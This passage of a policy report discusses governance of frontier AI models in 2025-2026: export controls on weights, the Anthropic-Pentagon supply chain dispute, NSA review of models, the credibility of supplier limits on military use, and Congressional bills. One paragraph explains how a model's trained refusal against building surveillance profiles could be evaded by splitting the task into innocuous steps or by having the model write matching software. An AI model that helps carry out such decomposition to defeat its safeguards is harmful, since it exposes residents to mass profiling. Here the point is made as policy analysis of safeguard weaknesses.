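The "first look" matters most for the conflict between spying and repair. Some agency has to receive these findings, and VandeHei argues that only the NSA has the staff and skill to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. But the NSA also has the strongest reason to delay a fix. The government could reduce that conflict by also sending each finding to a civilian body, as the labs did in the summer, and by setting a date after which the finder may publish. Soghoian would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian cryptography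 standards, speak for the government instead of the NSA.

The two companies' public positions differ in emphasis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to make such decisions, because of its strong interest in encryption. The day before, OpenAI and Anthropic had issued a joint statement citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company can let the government decide and still hope that it decides against a long pause.

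If the NSA's proposals became law, a company could challenge them in court, but a court would have nothing to decide if a lab paused voluntarily. In the 1990s the government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes and required a licence to publish it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued, and in 1999 an appeals panel held by two votes to one that the rule violated his freedom of speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court ruled again. The case helps a lab that wants to publish a paper but does not settle the matter, and a judge might treat a working method for breaking live systems differently from a student's program.

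### Access across borders

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department, which controls exports of American technology, extended those controls to model weights for the first time. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted companies based in the United States and 18 allies. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, and all published weights, because a licence cannot control a file that anyone can download.

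On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them second-class status. Defenders of the rule answered that stolen or exported weights are a permanent loss, since the new holder can copy them and remove the model's safeguards.

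The rule covered transfers of model weights, not ordinary use of a model over the internet, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could have kept paying for Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company more than 50% owned from China or another unsupported country, wherever it operates, though no US law required this. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the bar would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law could force such customers to share data with intelligence services, as foreign governments had argued about Huawei, and that the customers could use Claude's answers to train rival models.

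Here Anthropic was stricter than its home state. The ban also helped it commercially by keeping competitors from learning from its model. The ownership test is crude, since it shuts out a harmless game studio with a Chinese parent and misses a firm whose real owner hides behind a nominee. But Anthropic gave up money to impose the ban, which makes its stated reasons more believable.

China began to draft similar limits. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and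 other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026).

| Measure | What it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US weights rule, January 2025 (withdrawn that May) | Exports of closed weights above a training threshold | Published weights, companies from 18 allies, use as a service |
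| Anthropic's ownership bar, September 2025 | Any use by firms under Chinese control | Customers in supported countries with other owners |
| US directive on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 (ended after 18 days) | Any access by foreign persons, including staff | Access by Americans, though Anthropic first cut off everyone |
| China's draft list, October 2026 | Overseas deployment of restricted models, among other technologies | Use as a service, technology already public |

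The June directive was far broader than the January 2025 rule, which the same administration had withdrawn as too harsh on allies. The directive made no exception for allies and covered ordinary use. China's draft is closer to the January 2025 rule. It would let Chinese labs keep selling access abroad and would not affect weights that foreigners have already downloaded. But a lab whose foreign popularity depends on publishing its models might need the state's permission to release its next one. A foreign government that turns to Chinese open-weight models to escape an American cut-off therefore cannot be sure of getting later versions, though it can keep the one it has.

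Nvidia wants to sell AI chips to China, but the US government has repeatedly changed its position on which sales to allow. The government has restricted exports of the best AI chips since October 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions that the rules allowed. In April 2025 the government required a licence for one of these, the H20. In August it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25% share. Nvidia argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while critics answer that computing power is what Chinese labs lack most. The revenue share doesn't settle this disagreement, because it doesn't change how useful the chips are to Chinese labs. Beijing meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive,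 Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News.

### When a government may block a model

Export law lets the US government decide which foreigners may use a model. Its authority to stop a domestic release is much less clear, but it seems to have done so. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He likens this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it. He doesn't name the models or cite a legal basis, so outsiders cannot tell whether the labs obeyed an order or agreed to a request.

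On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws.

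Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. In February officials had called it a security risk days after it refused their terms, and Lin later found their reasons to be a pretext. A court hearing would make it harder for a government to hold up a model because it disliked the developer. It would also protect Anthropic's rivals and put on record a power that the NSA now appears to use out of public view.

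Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "imminent" in its test for blocking a model. Mythos could help attackers find flaws, but any catastrophe would depend on who used it and how, so a judge might well have found the danger serious but not imminent. Anthropic and OpenAI have themselves said that the weaknesses in cryptography are not an immediate threat, so the government would struggle to block the models that found them, even though it considered the matter serious enough to ask three companies to stop work.

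Evidence of a catastrophic risk may also come too late, because a lab can withdraw a model it hosts but nobody can recall published weights. A government that had to prove imminent harm might win its case only after the model had spread. A lower standard, such as allowing a short pause for testing on reasonable suspicion, would catch more dangerous models, but it would also stop more harmless ones and be easier for an official with a grudge to abuse.

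Critics had another reason to be suspicious, since Anthropic had written a rule that would apply to its own products. Unlicensed evaluators might go easy on the labs that hire them, and overriding state laws could remove existing duties. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Even if Congress wrote a strict test for courts to apply when a lab refuses a government request, it would not cover requests that labs accept. The government asked for the pause in cryptography research, and the labs agreed without anyone going to court. A lab that needs export licences, federal contracts and the NSA's goodwill has reasons to agree next time too.

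## Who should decide how a military uses a model

The courts in the Anthropic case ruled on two procurement laws and the Constitution. They left open the wider question of whether a company should be able to forbid its own government from using the company's product in legal ways. The Pentagon thinks it should not, and so do some people who dislike how Hegseth treated Anthropic.

### The government's argument

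The government's argument has three premises:

- Elected officials answer to voters for the use of force, so they should decide how the armed forces fight.
- A supplier that limits a lawful use hands part of that decision to people nobody elected.
- A commander cannot plan around a tool that may refuse.

If all three are true, a company that sells to the military should accept any lawful use.

In September 2026, a D.C. Circuit majority upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that AI weapons are dangerous, calling the technology's potential for misuse "obvious". But it wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary of war must balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

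The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in that court. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), its lawyer's reply to the August ruling against the Pentagon, makes a careful version of the argument. Thayer agrees with Judge Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, and accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm, and he doesn't accuse Anthropic of disloyalty.

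The premise about accountability is mostly sound. Congress can question a defence secretary and cut the department's budget, a court martial can try an officer, and voters can remove a president. But voters can only judge what they know about, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Minab school strike when Americans voted in November 2026. That is a good reason for stronger oversight of the Pentagon, but not for giving the decision to a chief executive, who would answer to even fewer people.

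### Refusing to sell and vetoing

A refusal to sell differs from a veto because it leaves the buyer free to go ahead with another supplier's help. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer restricted distribution of its products to keep US states from using them in lethal injections, which were legal. This made executions harder to arrange, but states didn't need Pfizer's permission to carry them out. Some found other drugs, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024.

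A supplier's refusal is closer to a veto if the buyer has no alternative, did not know about the limit when it signed, or is already using the product in an operation that the supplier can interrupt. Musk's refusal to extend Starlink to Crimea in 2022 was close to a veto, because Ukraine had no comparable network and its drones were already on their way. Anthropic's limits were in its terms from the start, and it could not access a model after delivering it. Its refusal resembled a veto only in that the Pentagon had no other frontier model on its classified systems.

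The D.C. Circuit majority's reading of the 2018 supply chain law blurs the distinction. According to CCIA, the majority took "deny", one of the harms the law covers, to mean "to decline to grant or allow", and held that a supplier's motive does not matter. Judge Henderson objected in her dissent that this would make a contractor a certain risk as soon as it was willing and able to enforce a limit the Pentagon thought unreasonable. Under the majority's reading, almost any software licence with a restriction could count as a security threat.

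Restrictions disrupt military planning much less when commanders know about them in advance. NATO commanders in Afghanistan worked for years with "national caveats", under which allied governments restricted what their troops could do. Germany, for example, kept most of its soldiers in the north. Commanders found the caveats frustrating but could plan around them. The comparison applies only to planning, because elected governments, not companies, imposed the caveats.

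The majority's best evidence on planning was the dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a live overseas operation. The judges wrote that the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". When a limit is vague, the two sides may not discover that they disagree until the operation has begun, so the Pentagon had good reason to demand precise limits, settled early. Removing limits altogether would not make a model predictable, since any model may still refuse a task or do it badly.

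### What "lawful" settles

The government's argument depends heavily on the word "lawful". From 2006 the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk, with the approval of the secret surveillance court. That approval was the only judicial ruling on whether the programme was lawful until December 2013, when a federal district judge found it probably unconstitutional. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the statute the government relied on had never authorised the programme. For most of those nine years, a supplier that had agreed to any lawful use would have had little contractual ground to object.

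Courts also examine the government's reasons less closely when it invokes national security. Just Security contrasts two Supreme Court cases. In 2018 the Court deferred to the president's security grounds for restricting travel from several countries, but in 2019 it rejected as "contrived" the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. Most military uses of AI are closer to the travel case, so in practice the department's own lawyers often decide whether a use is lawful.

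The government can reply that a company's lawyers are no better at interpreting the law than its own, and that a democracy has courts and a legislature to correct officials who misread it. That is a good argument against giving a company the final say on what the law means. But Anthropic wanted a contract term stricter than the law. The Pentagon accepted such a term, though a loosely worded one, in its March 2026 amendment with OpenAI, so it evidently does not think every private limit on a lawful use is undemocratic.

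### Limits based on reliability and on morals

A manufacturer that tells an army not to drive a truck across a river deeper than a metre is passing on what it knows about the truck. If it says the army must not use the truck to invade a neighbour, it is expressing a moral view, on which it has no special knowledge. The army should take the advice about rivers seriously, and can test it by driving a truck into one. The manufacturer may still refuse to sell trucks for an invasion, as anyone may refuse to take part in something they think is wrong, but it cannot claim that its engineering knowledge gives it authority on whether the invasion is right.

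Anthropic objected on grounds of both reliability and principle, and did not always keep the two apart. Judge Lin's March order, posted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, summarised the company's position as being that Claude was "not ready for safe use" in lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. That reason fits the weapons better than the surveillance, because surveillance worried the company more as models improved. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), by members of an advisory board on legal reviews, describes the dispute as mainly about the company's ethical and legal principles.

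A supplier should therefore say whether it is setting a limit for reliability or moral reasons. If the reason is reliability, the supplier should show the buyer its evidence and say what result would make it lift the limit. If the reason is moral, more testing will not change the supplier's position, and the buyer should look for another supplier.

### The case for the company

A company's case for setting limits rests partly on the First Amendment. FIRE (2026), a free speech group, argued in a brief with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others that it protects the choices people at Anthropic made in creating Claude and writing its usage policy. If so, the company doesn't have to justify its limits, just as a newspaper doesn't have to justify what it prints. This is a reason not to force the company to change its model, but it doesn't show that the public is better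 off when the company decides.

A company's owners also have political and financial interests. Lawfare reported that government lawyers in the San Francisco case worried that Anthropic might use undisclosed guardrails to enforce its own views. Anthropic's chief executive had complained in a staff memo that the administration disfavoured the company partly for not supporting Trump. Musk had publicly criticised Zelensky around the time that Ukraine's Starshield terminals slowed down. People who welcome Anthropic's two limits might not accept a limit set by an owner whose politics they dislike.

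A company does not have to explain a change to its limits on military use, so people who rely on those limits for protection can lose it suddenly. The Pentagon had to put its finding against Anthropic in writing, notify Congress and defend the finding before judges. No comparable rule made OpenAI justify dropping its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, or Google justify removing its pledge on weapons a year later.

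Companies also apply their limits unevenly. Anthropic's surveillance limit covers Americans, but by January 2026 its terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. The company could answer that a government's power over its own residents threatens elections and courts in a way that spying abroad does not, but that distinction does not protect people abroad, such as a Pakistani whose messages the model reads.

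In *Testing the Limits* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, argue that companies' red lines set a remarkably low bar because they focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. A model could rank a thousand targets for an officer who approves each one in a few seconds without violating either of Anthropic's limits. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company, but objects that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO".

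### Three hard cases

Suppose a model searches for mobile missile launchers, and an army wants it to attack without waiting for a person to approve. In a test it examines 1,000 vehicles, 40 of them launchers. It finds 36 of the launchers and wrongly flags 24 of the other 960 vehicles. The army can truthfully say that the model classified 97% of the vehicles correctly, and the maker that 40% of the vehicles the model would attack (24 of 60) are not launchers.

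The maker should insist that the officials who decide know the second figure. But whether the error rate is acceptable depends on how many people a missed launcher could kill and how often tired soldiers make the same mistake. The government has a better claim to judge that, because its officials answer for both kinds of death. The maker may still decline to take part, but it should then admit that it is objecting to the army's judgment, not reporting a fault in the product. The maker and the government might avoid this dispute by agreeing in advance on a test and a pass mark, and ending the limit once the model passes.

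The government's argument is most persuasive when a military depends on a single supplier in wartime. The war on Iran began the day after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic, while the Pentagon still depended on Claude. An army cannot change suppliers in the middle of a campaign, so a refusal that would be an ordinary business decision in peacetime may lead to deaths.

So a sole supplier should not suddenly withdraw what soldiers already rely on, and Anthropic had promised to help with a smooth transition. But soldiers' reliance does not by itself oblige the supplier to accept uses its contract never allowed, which is what the Pentagon wanted. The Pentagon had also chosen to depend on one model, as Emil Michael later conceded.

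The answer could change in a worse emergency. If enemy jamming cut the links to every remotely operated drone, and only an autonomous version of the supplier's model could protect a city, the owner could in effect veto the country's defence by refusing on grounds of conscience. The government would do better to overcome that refusal with an order under a statute, which the company could challenge in court, than with a threat on social media.

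If a government has begun to ignore court rulings on what the law is, its promise to use a model only for lawful purposes means little. A surveillance programme once needed thousands of people, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. If a model does most of their work, that check weakens, and the supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left.

It is hard to tell when a government has reached that point. Officials seldom announce that they will defy the courts, and more often miss a deadline or obey only part of an order. Lawfare, a website on national security law, tracks US government non-compliance in habeas corpus cases, in which people challenge their detention. But the same government complied for five months with Judge Lin's order to lift its ban on Anthropic. Any administration's opponents, who may include a company's owners, will be tempted to say that it has reached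 that point.

A contract could instead rely on an outside trigger, such as a court finding that the agency using the model had defied an order. But a supplier that had already delivered a copy of the model could only refuse to supply the next version. A government willing to defy judges might also seize the weights, so the supplier's refusal is a weak substitute for a court.

### Congress, several suppliers and independent tests

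Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic". An article in Lawfare pointed out that this is an argument for Congress to make the rules, since a defence secretary bargaining with a chief executive isn't especially democratic either. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, had made a similar case before the ban in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026), which calls the existing process "ad hoc haggling". Some of the Pentagon's supporters agree. Robert Maginnis, a retired Army officer, wrote on Fox News that America "cannot subcontract the high ground", but he also wants Congress to ban mass domestic surveillance with AI unless there are strict constitutional safeguards.

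The proposals differ in how much lawmakers would have to foresee. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would set a statutory minimum decision time for autonomous lethal attacks. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, so such a law would need an exception for defence. Extra time also helps only if someone uses it to check the target. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, would have the executive obtain congressional approval before using advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse. Congress would not have to predict every misuse, but a majority loyal to the president might approve every request.

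Legislation would answer most of the objection that private limits are undemocratic, and it would bind every supplier and administration until Congress changed it. But Congress may fail to act, as it did with the bill on purchased data. Until it does act, a limit in a supplier's contract is reasonable, provided that the government can buy elsewhere and the limit is clear before anyone relies on the product.

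Having several suppliers is the quickest way to keep one company's refusal from becoming a veto. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends building systems that let the military replace one model with another, and notes that purchasing guidance already stresses the right to return to an earlier version. But a buyer with eight suppliers can choose the one with the loosest terms, so competition helps commanders but not people who might need protection from surveillance. Competition also requires companies to keep selling to the government. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, warned that technology firms would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a security finding.

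Independent testing before deployment could settle factual disagreements like the one about the launchers, because neither the maker nor the commander would be judging their own work. The Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could do this testing. Congress created the office in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and it reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half.

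## Which commitments on military use and access hold up

Until Congress sets rules for military AI, people who might be harmed by its misuse depend partly on suppliers' promises. A commitment is credible if others can expect the firm to keep it because breaking it would hurt the firm more than keeping it. Since 2018, technology firms have made many promises about military use and access, and have changed or dropped several.

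### Six forms of promise

| Form | Who can change it | Who would notice a breach | How long an example lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | The company, at any time | Staff, journalists and anyone who compares old and new versions | Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance: June 2018 to February 2025 |
| Contract clause | Both sides together, though a customer can demand a change | The customer, and the supplier only if it can see the use | Anthropic's two limits at the Pentagon: 2024 to March 2026 |
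| Limit trained into the model | The company, with each new model, or anyone who holds the weights | Users, when the model refuses or stops refusing | Claude's refusals to staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention: part of 2025 |
| Control of the running service | The company at once, or the home state by order | The supplier from its logs, and customers when service stops | Musk's promise not to turn off Ukraine's terminals: 19 months before Starshield began cutting out on fast drones |
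| Charter or share structure | Directors, shareholders or trustees, under the company's own rules | Shareholders and state attorneys general | OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns: 2019 to 2025 |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Courts, inspectors general and congressional committees, if they learn of the use | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act: since 1978, with large changes in 2008 |

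These examples are few, and several of the commitments ended between 2024 and 2026, when the whole industry was moving towards defence work. Still, none that a company could change on its own lasted ten years.

Control of the running service looks like the strongest form of commitment, because the supplier can act without going to court. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, a presidential memo of June 2026 barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's prior approval. The government has a good reason for this rule, since a model that stops mid-operation could get soldiers killed. But under the same rule, a lab that caught the Pentagon misusing a hosted model might have to ask the government for permission to stop the misuse.

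A company's charter sets out who runs it but seldom limits what they may sell. Anthropic's trust can choose most of the board, but that board could still sign a contract permitting all lawful uses if it believed this served the company's public purpose.

Commitments written into statute last longest, but they have little effect on a use that nobody outside the agency knows about. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records, for example, ran for about nine years before an appeals court ruled against it.

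### When a promise is worth keeping

A firm that considers only its own interests will refuse to drop a promise if

V > C + p × L

V, the promise's value to the firm, consists of the customers, staff and investors it would lose by dropping the promise, plus whatever its owners would give up to avoid doing something they think wrong. C is the value of the contract the firm loses by refusing, p is the chance that the government also punishes the firm, and L is the loss from that punishment.

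The 2026 litigation supplies rough figures for C and L. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, which overstates C, because the firm might never have earned the full amount and would have had costs. For L, Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to cancellations. It also estimated that the full ban would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", according to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A company suing over its losses has a motive to estimate high, and Anthropic was telling customers at about the same time that the formal designation would not affect most of them.

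If $500 million stands for the low end of those claims and $3 billion for the high end, the promise must be worth more than these amounts:

| Chance of punishment | Punishment costs $500 million | Punishment costs $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 million | $200 million |
| 10% | $250 million | $500 million |
| 50% | $450 million | $1.7 billion |

Before 2026 an American firm could reasonably think it would almost certainly not be punished for limiting military use, since Google had left Project Maven and later won a share of the Pentagon's cloud work. Suppose a rival lab valued its own limit on surveillance at $400 million. It would have kept the limit in 2025. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, it would drop the limit if it saw even a 15% chance of a $3 billion loss, because the expected loss would be $450 million. It would do so without changing its opinion of surveillance and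 without the government having to threaten it.

Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members feared similar treatment. Google accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April, and eight suppliers had agreements for lawful use by May. The timing alone doesn't prove that the threat made these firms sign, because several had loosened their rules before the dispute.

The courts have since struck down the broad ban and upheld the narrower designation, which changes the calculation. A firm might now see a 5% chance of a broad ban costing $3 billion and a 50% chance of a narrow designation costing $500 million. These risks add $150 million and $250 million in expected costs to the earlier $200 million, so its promise would have to be worth more than $600 million, three times as much as before the dispute.

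V also depends on whether anyone would find out. Suppose a lab would lose $1 billion in business if customers learned that it had let an agency ignore its limit, but there is only a one in five chance they would find out. The expected loss is then $200 million, which no longer exceeds even the value of the contract. A lab under pressure may therefore keep its policy on its website but interpret it loosely, and better detection can do more to prevent this than stricter wording.

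A public fight gives a company more reason to keep its commitment. Claude briefly topped Apple's list of free downloads after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and users who joined because of the refusal would be the first to leave if the company gave in. Some owners also act on their convictions even when it is unprofitable, as Ladar Levison did when he closed Lavabit, his encrypted email service, in 2013.

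### One promise in four drafts

Consider the promise "our model will not be used for mass domestic surveillance". It does not define "mass" or "surveillance", and it names nobody who has to prevent the use. A lab or a legislature could write it more carefully in four ways:

- Published policy: "Customers may not use our models for mass surveillance of people in the United States."
- Contract clause: "The agency shall not use the model to match or analyse records about people in the United States without a documented legal reason concerning each person. This covers bought and public data, and applies whatever later law or policy permits. The agency shall put the same term in its contractors' agreements, and a security-cleared auditor shall inspect the logs every three months."
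- Trained limit: "Refuse to build profiles of many identifiable people in the United States by matching records from different sources."
- Statute: "No federal agency may use artificial intelligence to identify, track or profile a person in the United States without a documented legal reason concerning that person, whatever the source of the data."

Suppose an intelligence agency buys location records for half a million phones in one city. It wants a model to match them with car registrations and voter rolls and to write a profile of each resident.

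| Event | Published policy | Contract clause | Trained limit | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency joins lawfully bought data | Agency can argue that this is not surveillance | Forbids it | Works only if the model recognises the task | Forbids it |
| The model arrives through an integrator | Applies only if the integrator passes it on | Holds if every contract in the chain repeats it | Travels with the model | Applies to the agency |
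| The government changes its rules | Stays until the company changes it | Holds until the agency renegotiates | Stays until the next model | Overrides new agency rules, but not a new law |
| A rival signs without the limit | Agency switches | Agency switches | Agency switches | Covers the rival's model too |

The contract clause covers bought data because it applies to the act of matching records, regardless of what the agency intended. OpenAI's amended contract forbids only "deliberate" tracking or monitoring.

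The limit trained into the model is easier to get around than it looks. An analyst could ask the model to match phone numbers to addresses one day and addresses to names the next, and neither task resembles surveillance. The analyst could also have the model write ordinary matching software, then run it without the model. The limit might also block a health researcher tracing an outbreak. The limit works best against a crude request from someone who doesn't expect a refusal.

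A contract clause is weaker when the lab sells through an integrator. The integrator may accept the lab's terms, but it has little reason to report its own customer if it wants another government contract. The lab therefore needs the right to enforce the clause directly against the agency, or an auditor who reports to both sides.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that on June 5, 2026, Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Because OpenAI's contract cites the 2023 version by date, the company can argue that the older standard still binds the Pentagon. It cannot make that argument about its published surveillance terms, because they cite laws without dates. A limit that does not mention the law stays the same when the law changes, although the agency may ask to renegotiate it, as the Pentagon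 did with Anthropic.

Only the statute still protects the city's residents after a rival signs a contract without the limit. Under the other three forms, a lab can keep its own model out of the project, but the agency can build the profiles with another lab's model. A statute also makes it easier for a lab to keep its promise, because no competitor can win the contract by dropping the limit. The European Union's AI Act would not help European labs in this way, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin points out that a European lab refusing a military use would be relying on its contract.

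### Equal treatment of allied customers

A lab might promise customers in allied countries the same models, on the same day and on the same terms, as customers at home. It can put this promise in a policy or a contract, but it could not have kept it under the US directive of June 2026. Contracts commonly excuse a supplier from doing what the law forbids, so a German hospital might get a refund but not the model. According to Constantin, developers in India lost the two suspended models overnight. The lab's control of the service doesn't protect foreign customers either, because the lab uses that control to carry out the government's order.

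A law could exempt allies from such orders. The January 2025 rule on model weights exempted 18 allies, but it was only a regulation, and the next administration dropped it. An exemption passed by Congress would last longer. The objection is that an allied country may have weak security or let a model pass to an adversary, and a president may need to act within days.

Holding the weights is the only arrangement that lets a customer keep working after a cut-off. Most labs will not hand over the weights of their best models, and sending them abroad may need a licence. A lab can more credibly promise things it controls, such as announcing any cut-off the same day, helping customers move their data, refunding them, and contesting an order it thinks unlawful.

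A lab can also break a promise of equal treatment without any government order. For example, the launch partners Anthropic named for Mythos all had American headquarters. Starting with a few organisations made sense for a dangerous tool, but a customer in an allied country could ask the lab to publish its criteria for choosing them and to leave nationality out of those criteria.

### Joint commitments

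If the main weakness of a private limit is that a rival will sign a contract without it, labs could adopt the limit jointly. The signers of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord did something like this in 2018, though they left its main terms undefined. In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, pledged not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots. Two years later the Chinese army displayed rifle-carrying robot dogs that looked like Unitree's. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. That may be true, but a maker's pledge about its own sales cannot control what later buyers do.

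Joint promises may also violate competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are suspicious when rivals agree not to deal with a customer except on certain terms. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1990 the Court ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly stopped representing poor defendants until the city raised their fees, even though many people thought the fees were too low.

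The labs would have better arguments than the lawyers had. They would not be asking for more money, and courts often judge industry safety standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But the Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act, is part of the government whose business the labs would be refusing. Private plaintiffs can also sue for three times their losses. The labs could ask the department in advance whether it would object, but this would help only if the department said it would not.

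Labs can cooperate in some ways with little legal risk. Competitors may lobby Congress together, and each lab may read another's published terms and independently decide to copy them. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, though it did not bind either employer.

Joint commitments also face a democratic objection. When one lab refuses, the Pentagon can buy from another. If every capable lab refused under the same agreement, the government would have no other supplier, and the refusal would become the veto that Hegseth complained of. A joint limit on surveillance of Americans is easier to defend against this objection than a joint limit on weapons, because the military could still do its main job.

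### Exit terms and published clauses

Labs and governments could agree in advance on how a contract would end. It might require nine months' notice from either side, during which the lab would keep supporting existing uses at the same price, take on no new ones, and help test a replacement. The Pentagon's move away from Claude took about seven months, so nine months is realistic.

Anthropic had offered such help, but it had no assurance that the government would treat its departure as an ordinary end to a contract. Exit terms could not fully guarantee this, because an agency generally cannot sign away a power that Congress has given it, such as the power to designate a supplier. The Pentagon might also object that nine months' notice would not help if a war began in the eighth month.

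Two members of Congress tried to limit the government's power to punish companies. In an amendment listed by the House Armed Services Committee, one of them, California Democrat George Whitesides, proposed that the Pentagon notify domestic suppliers with a security clearance when it acts on a supply chain risk, and let them respond. The amendment would have covered Anthropic, which had a clearance, but officials could still have designated the company a supply chain risk after hearing its response.

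Representative Sam Liccardo proposed barring agencies from blacklisting firms that refuse to deploy high-risk technology products. His amendment to the Defense Production Act failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One opponent argued that Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI and should not try to fit the answer into an amendment. Under such a rule, a careless supplier could also claim protection for any refusal by calling it a matter of high risk.

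Publishing the contract clauses that limit military use would make breaches and loopholes easier to spot. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract within days of its partial publication. They would have been less likely to do so if the text had stayed secret.

A company can mislead the public by publishing a reassuring clause and withholding another that cancels it. Publishing exactly when a weapon system waits for a human might also let an enemy flood it with targets at that point, so it makes sense to show those operational details only to cleared congressional staff. That risk is a poor reason to hide a limit on surveillance of Americans, since knowing the limit would help an enemy little.

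According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the annual defence act that Congress passed and Trump signed in December 2025 calls for model contract terms for AI in the intelligence agencies. Standard terms would save small suppliers from negotiating alone, but if the agencies write the terms, the agencies may choose "any lawful use".

### The bills in Congress

U.S. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on March 17, 2026, during the weeks when Anthropic was first in court. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", regardless of where the data came from. This would cover the agency with half a million phone records. The bill allows no waiver of the surveillance ban, but the defence secretary could waive its separate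 limit on autonomous weapons for a year at a time after certifying that the system makes no more errors than trained operators at the same task.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to match a US person's identity across datasets, map that person's routines or assign them a threat score, among other things. It makes exceptions for consent, for cyber defence and for specific, credible threats to the Pentagon's people or facilities. A separate rule would stop the department from analysing bought or leaked data to get around privacy law, but only if evading the law is the "primary purpose", which would be hard to prove. The bill would let ships and bases defend themselves automatically against incoming attacks under human supervision, and the Pentagon could ask Congress to approve other weapons systems.

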